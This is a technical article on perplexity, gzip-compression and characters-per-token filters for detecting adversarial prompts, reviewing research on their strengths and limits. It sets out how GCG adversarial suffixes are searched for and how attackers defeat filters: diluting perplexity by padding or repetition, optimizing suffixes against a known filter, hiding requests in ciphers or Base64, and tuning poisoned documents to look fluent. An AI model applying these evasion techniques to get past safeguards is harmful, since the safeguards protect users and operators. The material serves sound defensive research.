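# Perplexity and compression signals as defenses against adversarial prompts and inputs

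## What perplexity and compressed length measure, and which attacks they are meant to catch

Some attacks on large language models consist of text that no person would write. A perplexity filter is meant to catch such text before the model responds to it. The filter scores each input by how improbable it is according to a language model, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the operator blocks the text or checks it more closely. A compression filter instead uses the number of bytes the text takes up after compression by a program such as gzip. Interest in these filters dates mostly from 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described an automated attack whose output looks like gibberish. The scores are much older and come from information theory, and their definitions explain much of what a filter can and cannot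 catch.

### Surprisal, cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surprisal of the token that actually appears is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$s(x_i) = -\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ denotes all the tokens before the $i$-th. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of about 6.9 nats. Natural logarithms give surprisal in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Shannon (1948) based information theory on this logarithmic measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, partly because it makes information additive, so that two punched cards hold twice as much as one. He also left meaning out of the theory as "irrelevant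 to the engineering problem", and anything built on surprisal, including a filter, leaves it out too.

Cross-entropy is the average surprisal when one source produces the text and a model of some other source predicts it. If $p$ is the true source and $q$ the model, then, as Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, set out,

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)$$

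The first term is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the source itself is. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the amount added by using the wrong model, and it is never negative. Either term can give a harmless prompt a high score. A list of serial numbers is hard to predict under any model, while a Finnish recipe is hard to predict mainly under a model trained on little Finnish.

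On a single text of $n$ tokens, a filter estimates the cross-entropy by averaging the surprisals. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use this formula with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, as the reference model. Many papers plot the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 1,000 appears as 6.9. Without the division by $n$, a long prompt would fail the filter on length alone. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, omit the division from their first formula but include it in the rule their filter applies.

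Suppose a model assigns these invented probabilities to the tokens of "Please water the plants":

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| water | 0.02 | 3.91 | 5.64 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| plants | 0.2 | 1.61 | 2.32 |
| Whole sentence | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 13.29 |

The probabilities multiply and the surprisals add (the small mismatch in the last column is rounding). Dividing 9.21 by four gives an average of 2.30 nats, and the exponential of that is a perplexity of 10. If "seventeen" replaces "plants" and has a probability of 0.00002, its surprisal is 10.8 nats, the average rises to 4.61 nats, and the perplexity rises tenfold to 100. In a forty-token prompt, the same swap would raise the perplexity by only about a quarter, so some filters use windowed perplexity, the highest value in any short stretch.

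A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens at every step. In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three colour words. If all three are equally likely, every text has a perplexity of 3. If "red" has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89.

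The score depends on the model as well as the text. The same chapter reports three perplexities for one set of *Wall Street Journal* articles: 962 under a model that ignores context, 170 under one that uses the preceding word, and 109 under one that uses the preceding two. The score also depends on how the text is divided. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that GPT-2 Large scores 19.44 on a set of Wikipedia articles cut into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 on the same articles when the blocks overlap, which gives most tokens more preceding context. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference model and scoring procedure.

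Short texts have higher perplexity because the first few tokens have almost no context. Perplexity also has little to do with meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad" and 1,044.97 for "This film is goodd", so a typo that preserves the meaning raises the score far more than a word change that reverses it.

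### Prediction and compression are the same task

The values in the last column of the table are also code lengths. An ideal lossless coder spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on a symbol of probability $p$, and Shannon proved that no code can do better on average. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains how arithmetic coding comes very close to this limit with any model that outputs probabilities.

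The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one slice per possible token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the slice for the token that appears, then divides that slice in the same way for the next token, and so on to the end of the text. The final slice is as wide as the probability of the whole text, which is 0.0001 for "Please water the plants", and the code is a short binary fraction that identifies that slice. Narrower slices need more binary digits. The sentence has an ideal length of 13.29 bits, and rounding adds about one bit. With "seventeen" at the end, the ideal length doubles to 26.6 bits. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly.

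Developers train language models by minimizing average surprisal, so training a better predictor also trains a better compressor. Conversely, a compressor that stores a text in $\ell$ bits implicitly assigns it a probability of $2^{-\ell}$. A perplexity filter is thus a compression filter with an unusually strong compressor, and the base-2 logarithm of a text's perplexity is the text's compressed length in bits per token.

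gzip contains no language model. It keeps the last 32 kilobytes or so of its input and, when the coming bytes repeat a stretch in that window, it writes a short pointer (how far back, how many bytes) in their place. A second stage gives the commonest symbols the shortest codes.

Large language models compress text much more than gzip does. Delétang and colleagues cut Wikipedia text into pieces of 2,048 bytes and found that gzip shrank them to 48.1% of their size, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 shrank them to 8.9%. The Llama 2 figure leaves out the size of the model, which matters for storage but not for a filter that only needs the score. On the uncut file gzip reached 32.3%, because it had more earlier text to refer back to. Many prompts are shorter than 2,048 bytes, so gzip has little earlier text to use when it compresses one alone. It is more useful for comparing new text with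 a body of earlier text, and defenders use it this way on the logs of AI agents, through measures such as normalized compression distance.

Both scores stand in for a quantity that nobody can compute. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a text is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text and halts. It needs no assumption about where the text came from, but no algorithm can find it for every text. What a compressor does supply is an upper bound. For any lossless compressor $C$, as Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, writes,

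$$K(x) \leq |C(x)| + c_C$$

where $|C(x)|$ is the compressed length and $c_C$ depends on the compressor alone. Shportko treats perplexity as a stand-in of the same kind on an exponential scale.

Compressed length gives only an upper bound on a text's complexity. gzip finds no useful repeats in a million digits of pi, yet a short program can print them all. A high score may therefore mean that the text is dense with information or that the compressor missed a pattern. Treating perplexity as a measure of complexity requires assuming that the model predicts the source almost perfectly, which Shportko calls the strongest of the assumptions involved. This assumption is plainly false for a filter on real prompts, but the score is still useful as a measure of how badly a text fits one particular model.

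### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the GCG search

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu et al., 2024) sorts jailbreaks into white-box attacks, which use the target model's internals, and black-box attacks, which do not. People write many jailbreaks by hand, for instance by wrapping the request in a fictional scenario.

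In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker plants instructions in material the model processes for them, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows those instructions instead of doing the user's task. Google tried a perplexity filter on retrieved emails in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) and expected it to work only against attacks that people cannot read.

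Unreadable attacks come mostly from automated search. An adversarial suffix is a string that such a search produces and that the attacker appends to a request. The best-known search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced. Its objective is narrow. The attacker picks a target opening for the reply, a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it, and looks for the suffix that minimizes

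$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt with its suffix and $x^{\star}$ is the target opening, $H$ tokens long. The idea is that a model which has begun to agree will usually carry on.

The search starts from a dummy suffix of 20 tokens and runs for 500 steps. At each step, the gradient of the loss gives a rough estimate of which single-token swaps would make the opening more likely. The algorithm draws a random batch of the promising swaps, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Jain and colleagues put the total at 513,000 model evaluations, spread over two models. With this search, Zou and colleagues found a single suffix that made Llama-2-7B-Chat attempt 84% of 100 harmful requests not used in the search. Suffixes from open models also worked on some commercial systems of the time.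 With several suffixes tried per request, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

The loss is the surprisal of the reply and doesn't include the surprisal of the prompt. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) also notes that no term in the objective constrains the fluency of the suffix. An English word therefore has no advantage over a fragment of markup unless it lowers the loss more.

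A search that doesn't favor readable text will almost always end on gibberish, because readable suffixes are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Vicuna, one of the models Zou and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. If ordinary text has a perplexity of around 20, only about $20^{20}$, or $10^{26}$, of them resemble ordinary text. That still leaves an attacker who looks specifically for readable suffixes with many to find.

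Perplexity filters detect the effects of this omission. Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The only ones below 200 still had the dummy suffix, a row of exclamation marks, and they scored under 18 because the row is very predictable, though meaningless. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 29,885 for GCG suffixes, averaged over three Qwen models. That figure is higher partly because it covers only the suffix and excludes the readable request before it.

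Perplexity is the best test for truly random strings. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports this result in a setting where the attacker runs the filter. The owner of a model plants secret queries with known answers to prove ownership later, and a thief uses a perplexity filter to detect and refuse those queries. With perplexity computed by a small Llama model, the filter separated 128 GCG-style queries from real user prompts almost perfectly.

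The reason takes two lines. If every token is equally likely, a text of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ has probability $V^{-n}$. The logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the reference model and this value, per token, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{p_\theta(x)}{V^{-n}} = \ln V - \ln \mathrm{PPL}(x)$$

For texts of a given length, a threshold on perplexity is equivalent to a threshold on the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more random strings at the same false-alarm rate.

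The guarantee holds only if harmless text follows the reference model's distribution and attacks are uniformly random. Users often break the first condition, and Alon and Kamfonas found harmless prompts that scored ten times higher than the attacks. Attackers can break the second by making their attacks readable. The 79 human-written jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's data scored like ordinary text, and *Logit-Gap Steering* reports a median perplexity of 23 for fluent attacks, which are suffixes found by a search that rewards readability.

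### False alarms, detection and success

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter flags. Both this rate and the share of attacks the filter catches depend on the threshold. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

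Suppose three attacks have perplexities of 40, 900 and 2,000, and four harmless prompts have perplexities of 20, 35, 60 and 1,200. The attack has the higher score in nine of the twelve possible pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 1,000 catches one of the three attacks and has a false positive rate of 25%. Lowering it to 500 catches a second attack without flagging any more harmless prompts. No threshold catches the attack at 40 without flagging at least half of the harmless prompts. An operator has to use one threshold, usually one that flags very few harmless prompts, and detection at that threshold can be poor even when the AUROC is respectable.

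Attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the forbidden behavior. Zou and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the model makes a reasonable effort to carry out the request, which sometimes takes a human to judge. Their figures are for models without a filter. To judge a defense, one must count successes with the filter in place, because an attack must both pass the filter and jailbreak the model. A suffix that jailbreaks an unfiltered model 80% of the time but passes the filter only 10% of the time succeeds at most 10% of the time.

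### What the attacker knows

All of these numbers depend on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguished three kinds of attacker in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and the same distinction applies to text. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. Someone who runs GCG as published against a model with a perplexity filter is in this position. The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place but has no access to it. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows every part of the detector. For a perplexity filter, this means the reference model and the rule that turns surprisals into a score, which are the two components *LatentBreak* (2025) identifies, as well as the threshold.

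Carlini and Wagner treat the first case as the minimum test, because a detector that fails it will also fail the harder ones. For the perfect-knowledge case, they write a new loss function that rewards fooling the classifier and the detector together. In the limited-knowledge case, the attacker trains a substitute detector, finds inputs that defeat it, and hopes they also defeat the real one. Attacks designed for the ten image detectors defeated all of them.

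Jain and colleagues doubt that defenses for language models should be judged against attackers with perfect knowledge. Companies keep their models' weights and moderation details secret, and an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, without needing an adversarial suffix. Jain and colleagues would accept a defense that is robust when key parts of it are hidden, and they regard robustness against perfect knowledge as an aspiration.

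The argument is reasonable for defenses in general, but little about a perplexity filter is secret. The formula is public, and so are many of the language models that operators might use as a reference. An attacker can estimate the threshold by submitting odd but harmless prompts and noting which ones the system blocks. The middle attacker is therefore probably closer to the perfectly informed one here than in most of computer security. Knowing the filter can also change the result completely. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a perplexity filter separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts without error. After the researchers optimized the suffixes against the filter, the attacks had much lower perplexity than the natural prompts.

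## Choosing how to score a prompt

A perplexity filter needs a rule that turns a list of surprisals into one score. The simplest rule averages them over the whole prompt, but an attacker can lower that average just by making the prompt longer. Most alternatives proposed since 2023 change either which stretch of text is averaged or which model supplies the probabilities. Each fixes some problem with the plain average, but most also introduce a new one.

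### Averaging over the whole prompt

Whole-prompt perplexity takes one pass of the reference model and gives one number, which is easy to log and to compare with a threshold. Suppose a request has $n_r$ tokens with an average surprisal of $a_r$, and an attacker appends a suffix of $n_s$ tokens with an average of $a_s$. Then

$$\ln \mathrm{PPL} = \frac{n_r a_r + n_s a_s}{n_r + n_s}$$

The longer the request, the less the suffix counts. With invented values of 3 nats per token for ordinary text and 8 for the suffix, the scores come out as follows:

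| Text scored | Tokens | Average surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 100 | 3.00 | 20 |
| Request with suffix | 120 | 3.83 | 46 |
| Long request with the same suffix | 1,020 | 3.10 | 22 |
| Ten-token window inside the suffix | 10 | 8.00 | 2,981 |

An operator who scores whole prompts would pass the 1,020-token prompt as ordinary text, although its last 20 tokens have a perplexity of nearly 3,000. Even a strict threshold of 100 doesn't help much, because an attacker needs only 43 tokens of ordinary text to hide this suffix.

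Dilution works in practice too. *GhostPrompt* (2026), an attack on models that take both images and text, appends an optimized suffix to the prompt, and a perplexity filter flagged almost all of these prompts. When the researchers repeated the prompt template four times before the suffix, the perplexity fell and the attack success rate recovered. Repetition is especially effective because a language model can predict a repeated passage almost perfectly, so the added tokens have much less than 3 nats each. *LatentBreak* describes the same effect in AutoDAN, which evolves long jailbreak templates from hand-written ones. The fluent template dominates the average and hides local spikes in perplexity.

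Length also distorts the scores of harmless prompts, but in the opposite direction. Alon and Kamfonas found that many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexities were single words or brief conversational phrases, often containing code, mathematics, misspellings or foreign words. GCG prompts are longer because each consists of a complete request plus a suffix. A perplexity of 2,000 is therefore much stronger evidence of an attack in a forty-token prompt than in a four-token one.

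Alon and Kamfonas used this by training a classifier on two features, perplexity and length in tokens. They chose LightGBM, a standard program that builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each tree asks questions such as whether the perplexity exceeds one value and the length another, so together the trees can carve out a region of the plane where attacks cluster. A single threshold can only draw one straight line across it. Attacks made up less than 1% of the data, so plain accuracy would tell little, and they tuned the classifier to maximize

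$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

with $\beta = 2$. Here $P$ is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks and $R$ is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and $\beta = 2$ gives more weight to catching attacks. The classifier scored 94.2% on held-out prompts, against 87.2% for the best single threshold on perplexity.

The improvement comes from fewer false alarms on short prompts, and it does nothing about dilution. All the machine-generated attacks came from one program at its default settings, which add about 20 tokens to a one-sentence request. An attacker who pads the request lowers the prompt's perplexity and makes it longer, so it resembles ordinary long prompts on both measures.

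### Scoring one stretch at a time

Windowed perplexity deals with dilution directly. Jain and colleagues cut the prompt into consecutive chunks of ten tokens and treat the prompt as suspicious if any chunk exceeds the threshold. *LatentBreak* instead slides the window along one token at a time and keeps the highest value:

$$\mathrm{MaxPPL}_W(x) = \max_{t}\ \exp\left(\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1} s(x_{t+i})\right)$$

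where $W$ is the window length and $s$ is the surprisal. Either version costs almost nothing extra, since the reference model has already computed every surprisal in its single pass over the prompt.

The choice between chunks and a sliding window matters when the attack string is short. Suppose a ten-token string averages 8 nats per token, the surrounding text averages 3, and the filter scores ten tokens at a time. If the string is split evenly across two chunks, each chunk averages 5.5 nats, for a perplexity of 245. With a sliding window, the highest perplexity is 2,981. A 20-token suffix always fills at least one ten-token chunk, so GCG in its published form gains nothing when a filter uses chunks instead of a sliding window. But an attacker can use fewer tokens. In attacks also optimized for low perplexity, Jain and colleagues' filter caught 10- and 5-token strings less often than 20-token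 ones. They tried several window lengths between 2 and 20 tokens, and 10 worked best on average.

A single odd word can sharply raise the score of a short window. In text averaging 3 nats per token, a one-token part number at 20 nats raises the perplexity of a ten-token window to 110 and that of a two-token window to almost 99,000. Whole-prompt averaging is too lenient with long prompts, but windowed scoring makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer, because the score is the maximum over all windows. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 991 sliding windows of ten tokens, and any one of them can set off the filter.

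An operator can also reduce dilution by leaving trusted text out of the score. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google computed the likelihood of the retrieved email alone, without the user's request or the system instructions. The attacker can still dilute the score by padding the email.

### Marking the suspicious tokens

Attack strings vary in length, so a fixed-length window may not match them. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this mismatch by labelling every token as ordinary ($c_i = 0$) or adversarial ($c_i = 1$) and inferring from the data where the suspicious span begins and ends.

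Their method compares two explanations of each token. Under the ordinary one, the token has the probability $p_{0,i}$ that a language model gives it. Under the adversarial one, an attacker drew it at random from all printable tokens, so $p_{1,i}$ is one divided by their number. Hu and colleagues accept that real attack searches are more complicated than this. The labels are those that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\left[(1-c_i)\ln p_{0,i} + c_i \ln p_{1,i}\right] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

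The first sum favours labels that fit the tokens. The term with $\lambda$ penalizes each change of label between neighbouring tokens, which makes the labels form runs. This idea comes from a statistical method called the fused lasso. The term with $\mu$ penalizes each marked token, or rewards it if $\mu$ is negative, and reflects how common the operator thinks attacks are.

With $V$ printable tokens, marking token $i$ changes the total by $\ln V + \mu - s_i$, apart from boundary penalties, so it can lower the total only when the surprisal $s_i$ is higher than $\ln V + \mu$. Hu and colleagues set $\lambda = 20$ and $\mu = -1$ by default. If $V$ is about 50,000, the threshold is 9.8 nats. Marking a suffix of 20 tokens at 12 nats each lowers the total by about 44 and adds the boundary penalty $\lambda$ only once, since the suffix runs to the end of the prompt, so the method marks it. Marking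 a lone rare word at 16 nats in the middle of a sentence lowers the total by about 6 but adds the penalty twice, so the word stays unmarked. The method can therefore tolerate the odd words that cause problems for short windows.

By the same arithmetic, the method would leave the suffix in the dilution example unmarked at any length, because its 8 nats per token are below the break-even point at these settings. A windowed filter with a threshold of 1,000 would catch it. The method assumes that attackers choose tokens at random, which makes it insensitive to strings that are odd but well short of random. Lowering $\mu$ to $-4$ would make the method mark this suffix, but it would also mark more harmless tokens.

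A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible labellings, but the algorithm doesn't need to try them all. At each token, it updates two running totals, the lowest for any labelling so far that ends in "ordinary" and the lowest for any that ends in "adversarial". It then works back from the end to recover the best labels. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Hu and colleagues also exclude the first token from the comparison, because it has no context and the method often mislabelled it.

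Their second version uses the same terms as a probability model, in which each label depends on its neighbours in a chain. It adds up the weights of all possible labellings, rather than picking the single best one, to give the probability that each token is adversarial and the probability that the prompt contains no adversarial tokens. The latter was 0.99997 for one plain request and about $10^{-27}$ with a GCG suffix attached. These numbers are posterior probabilities, although Hu and colleagues report them as p-values. A value as extreme as $10^{-27}$ mostly reflects how badly a GCG suffix fits the language model and how strict the assumption of random tokens is, so it shouldn't be read as a literal chance of error.

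Both versions correctly classified all 107 prompts with GCG suffixes and all 107 plain requests. The chain version marked 98.4% of the suffix tokens, and 90% of the tokens it marked belonged to a suffix. An operator can show a reviewer the marked words, or remove them and keep the rest of the request, which a single score for the whole prompt doesn't allow.

### Counting word pairs

All the scores so far depend on a neural network. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replace it with a table of counts. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a token from how often it followed the previous $N-1$ tokens in some large body of text:

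$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-N+1}, \ldots, w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-N+1}, \ldots, w_n)}{C(w_{n-N+1}, \ldots, w_{n-1})}$$

where $C$ is the number of times a sequence occurs. Perplexity over a window of $W$ tokens is then

$$\mathrm{PPL}_N = \left(\prod_{n=N}^{W} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-N+1}, \ldots, w_{n-1})}\right)^{\frac{1}{W-N+1}}$$

Boreiko and colleagues use pairs of tokens ($N = 2$), counted in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts. They add one to every count so that unseen pairs still have a small probability. The filter slides a window of eight tokens, or seven pairs, across the prompt and rejects the prompt if any window has a perplexity of 38,276 or more.

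That threshold is far higher than the values of 20 or 100 above because it corresponds to an average surprisal of 10.6 nats per pair. If a token occurs a million times in the counted text and a particular token never follows it, that pair has a probability of about one in a million and a surprisal of 13.8 nats. Suppose the common pairs in a window have 5 nats each. Then a window of seven pairs stays under the threshold with four unseen pairs and exceeds it with five, so the filter responds to clusters of very rare pairs.

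Boreiko and colleagues tested $N$ up to 6 and found that longer sequences made the filter worse, even though they capture more context. Even a trillion tokens contain only a tiny part of all possible six-token sequences, so ordinary sentences are full of sequences that don't appear in the data. The threshold then has to rise to let ordinary text through, which also lets attack strings through.

They give four reasons for preferring counts to a neural score. Scores from different language models aren't comparable, individual scores are hard to explain, neural networks can themselves be fooled by adversarial inputs, and they take a lot of compute to run. With counts, an operator can look up which pair caused a rejection and what kind of source that pair usually comes from. The filter is a table lookup and needs no GPU. Its scores on natural text also correlate well with Llama 2 perplexity.

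Their other argument is about how to test a defense. An attack on a filter that uses the target model's own perplexity must run that model on every candidate. In their experiments, this took about 4.5 times as much computation as attacking the n-gram filter and reached the same final success rate. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the neural filter only appears stronger because researchers run out of computation before they break it. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, consider a defense valuable in itself if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs. Boreiko and colleagues have the better case for research, since an attack that needs less computation reveals a weakness sooner. A 4.5-fold increase does help an operator, but it is too small to rely on.

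Scoring by counts works unevenly across languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests, with no attack text added, into twelve languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 26% of the Spanish versions, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish, but only 0.3% of the Japanese and none of the Chinese or Korean. They attribute the high rates to languages with many word forms and to a tokenizer built around English. The low rates for Japanese, Chinese and Korean are more surprising, because the counted text is officially English only. A likely reason is that the Llama 2 tokenizer breaks many Asian characters into single bytes, and there are so few possible pairs of bytes that nearly all of them are common. If so, the filter lets Chinese through because it can barely tell normal Chinese from nonsense.

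### Characters per token

The tokenizer can also serve as the detector, without any probabilities at all. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, divide the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens:

$$\mathrm{CPT}(x) = \frac{\text{characters in } x}{\text{tokens in } x}$$

A prompt's average number of characters per token is a compression ratio. Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a training text into a new token. Common strings end up as long tokens, while rare strings remain in pieces. The vocabulary works as a fixed dictionary, so text that resembles the training text takes few tokens to encode.

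Scoring a prompt by its characters per token is aimed at jailbreaks that, unlike GCG, hide a request in a cipher or an encoding that the model can decode but a safety filter fails to interpret. In Zychlinski and Kainan's example, a 613-character passage of English takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

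A larger test used about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets, each encoded in five ways: the Caesar cipher, Base64, binary digits, reversed text, and leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking numbers. Including the originals, this gave 120,000 texts, which were scored by characters per token with the tokenizers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The best thresholds were between 2.69 and 2.92, and accuracy over all encodings was between 99.7% and 99.9%. Reversed text was the hardest to classify, with 99.1% accuracy using Gemma's tokenizer. Flagging every text would have been about 83% accurate, because five in six were encoded.

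Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same texts they used for testing, but this inflates the result very little with one parameter and so much data. The selection of harmless prompts matters more, because people also paste hashes, keys and encoded files into chatbots for good reasons. There would be many more false alarms in a busy coding assistant than these prompt collections suggest.

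The score works on texts as short as about three tokens, so it can also be computed over a sliding window in a prompt that mixes plain and encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with a window of five tokens. The score fails on Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary writing also has few characters per token. As a second check, they run GPT-2's older, mostly English tokenizer, which often splits one Chinese character into several fragments, none of which is a valid character alone. Decoding the fragments one by one therefore gives more characters than the original text had, so a ratio of decoded to original characters above 1 identifies the script. They don't address encoded text in those scripts because they lack evidence that such attacks work.

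They also compared the method with perplexity, using small versions of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as reference models. The perplexities of original and encoded prompts overlapped, and the two groups separated clearly only with characters per token as a second measure. They plot these results but report no accuracy for perplexity, so the size of the method's advantage is unknown. The comparison is discouraging for Alon and Kamfonas's suggestion to try their own method on ciphers and Base64.

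The overlap makes sense because perplexity averages over tokens, and an encoding spreads the same message over more of them, each carrying less information. Binary is the clearest case. A token that holds three binary digits has only eight possible values, so a model that has recognized the format can keep the perplexity near 8 or below, which is lower than for ordinary English. A perplexity threshold would therefore pass a page of binary digits, even though no reader would call it normal text.

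Characters per token probably has the opposite weakness. A GCG search picks tokens from the model's vocabulary, which has many long ones, so a nonsensical suffix can still have an ordinary ratio. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test such suffixes. The score takes little extra compute because the system has to tokenize the prompt anyway, so an operator can run it alongside a perplexity filter.

### Flagging text that is too predictable

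Encoded and repeated text can both have lower perplexity than ordinary prose, which suggests adding a lower limit. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested a filter with both lower and upper limits on attacks against language models that grade essays, answers and code. They computed GPT-2 perplexity in windows of 50 tokens that overlapped by 25, and flagged a text if the perplexity was below 5 or above 100. They also flagged it if the standard deviation across windows exceeded 20, because they expected an injected passage to differ from the text around it. Between 38% and 58% of the attacks evaded the filter, depending on the type of attack.

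Both limits are hard to set. The harmless sentence "This film is good" has a GPT-2 perplexity of 137, which exceeds the upper limit. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a study of instructions planted in documents that a model retrieves, reports that repeating the malicious text lowered its perplexity to 14.4. That is below the average for clean documents but well above the lower limit of 5, although further repetition lowered it more.

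Raising the lower limit on perplexity can catch some poisoned documents, but it would also penalize the most reliable genuine passages. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes poisoned documents that a search procedure had refined until they were unusually coherent. On a set of financial texts, they had a mean perplexity of 11.4 under Llama 2, against 20.1 for the genuine documents. Flagging high perplexity gave an AUROC of 0.197, so flagging low perplexity instead would give 0.803. On general-knowledge questions the AUROC was 0.548, so reversing the rule there would gain nothing. A lower limit is reasonable as a check for extreme repetition, but it needs to stay low enough to avoid flagging clear, conventional writing.

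### Choosing the reference model

Using the model under attack as the reference model often takes the least extra compute, since it processes the prompt anyway. The Gemini report notes that a careful implementation may get the perplexity with no extra compute. Operators can instead choose a separate model suited to the task. *LatentBreak* compared the two arrangements, found that some separate models detect attacks better, and chose a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had hardened against jailbreaks.

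A small model can detect prompts that contain gibberish attacks. Hu and colleagues repeated their test with eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 2 with 13 billion, and all eight classified every prompt correctly. The larger models were better at locating the exact suffix. The overlap between marked tokens and the true suffix (tokens in both, divided by tokens in either) was 0.95 for the small GPT-2 and 0.998 for Llama 2 13B. Hu and colleagues recommend GPT-2 because it needs less than a gigabyte of memory and runs on an ordinary processor.

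Their harmless prompts were short, plain English requests, however, and a small model predicts other material less well. The Gemini report warns about code, web addresses and mathematics. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which looks for shifts in uncertainty inside a prompt, adds technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon. Such text scores high partly because the reference model was trained on too little like it. A model with broader training should therefore give harmless text lower scores. Random suffixes should still score as high as before, because no model can learn to predict a truly random string, so the gap widens. With ciphers the gap may narrow instead, since a stronger model is more likely to recognize the encoding and predict it well.

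The choice of scoring model can affect how often a filter blocks ordinary users. Jain and colleagues had each of five chat models, all with about 7 billion parameters, score its own inputs against its own threshold. Their windowed filter passed 97.5% of harmless instructions with ChatGLM but only 83.9% with Guanaco. Some of that difference comes from the thresholds. Each was the highest score the model gave to any of a set of unmodified harmful requests, so one unusual request can raise it a lot.

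An operator who changes the reference model needs a new threshold, even if the new model predicts text exactly as well as the old one. Suppose a text has a total surprisal of 300 nats under both models. If one tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, the perplexities are about 20 and 12. Dividing the surprisal by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this discrepancy.

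### gzip and perplexity can disagree

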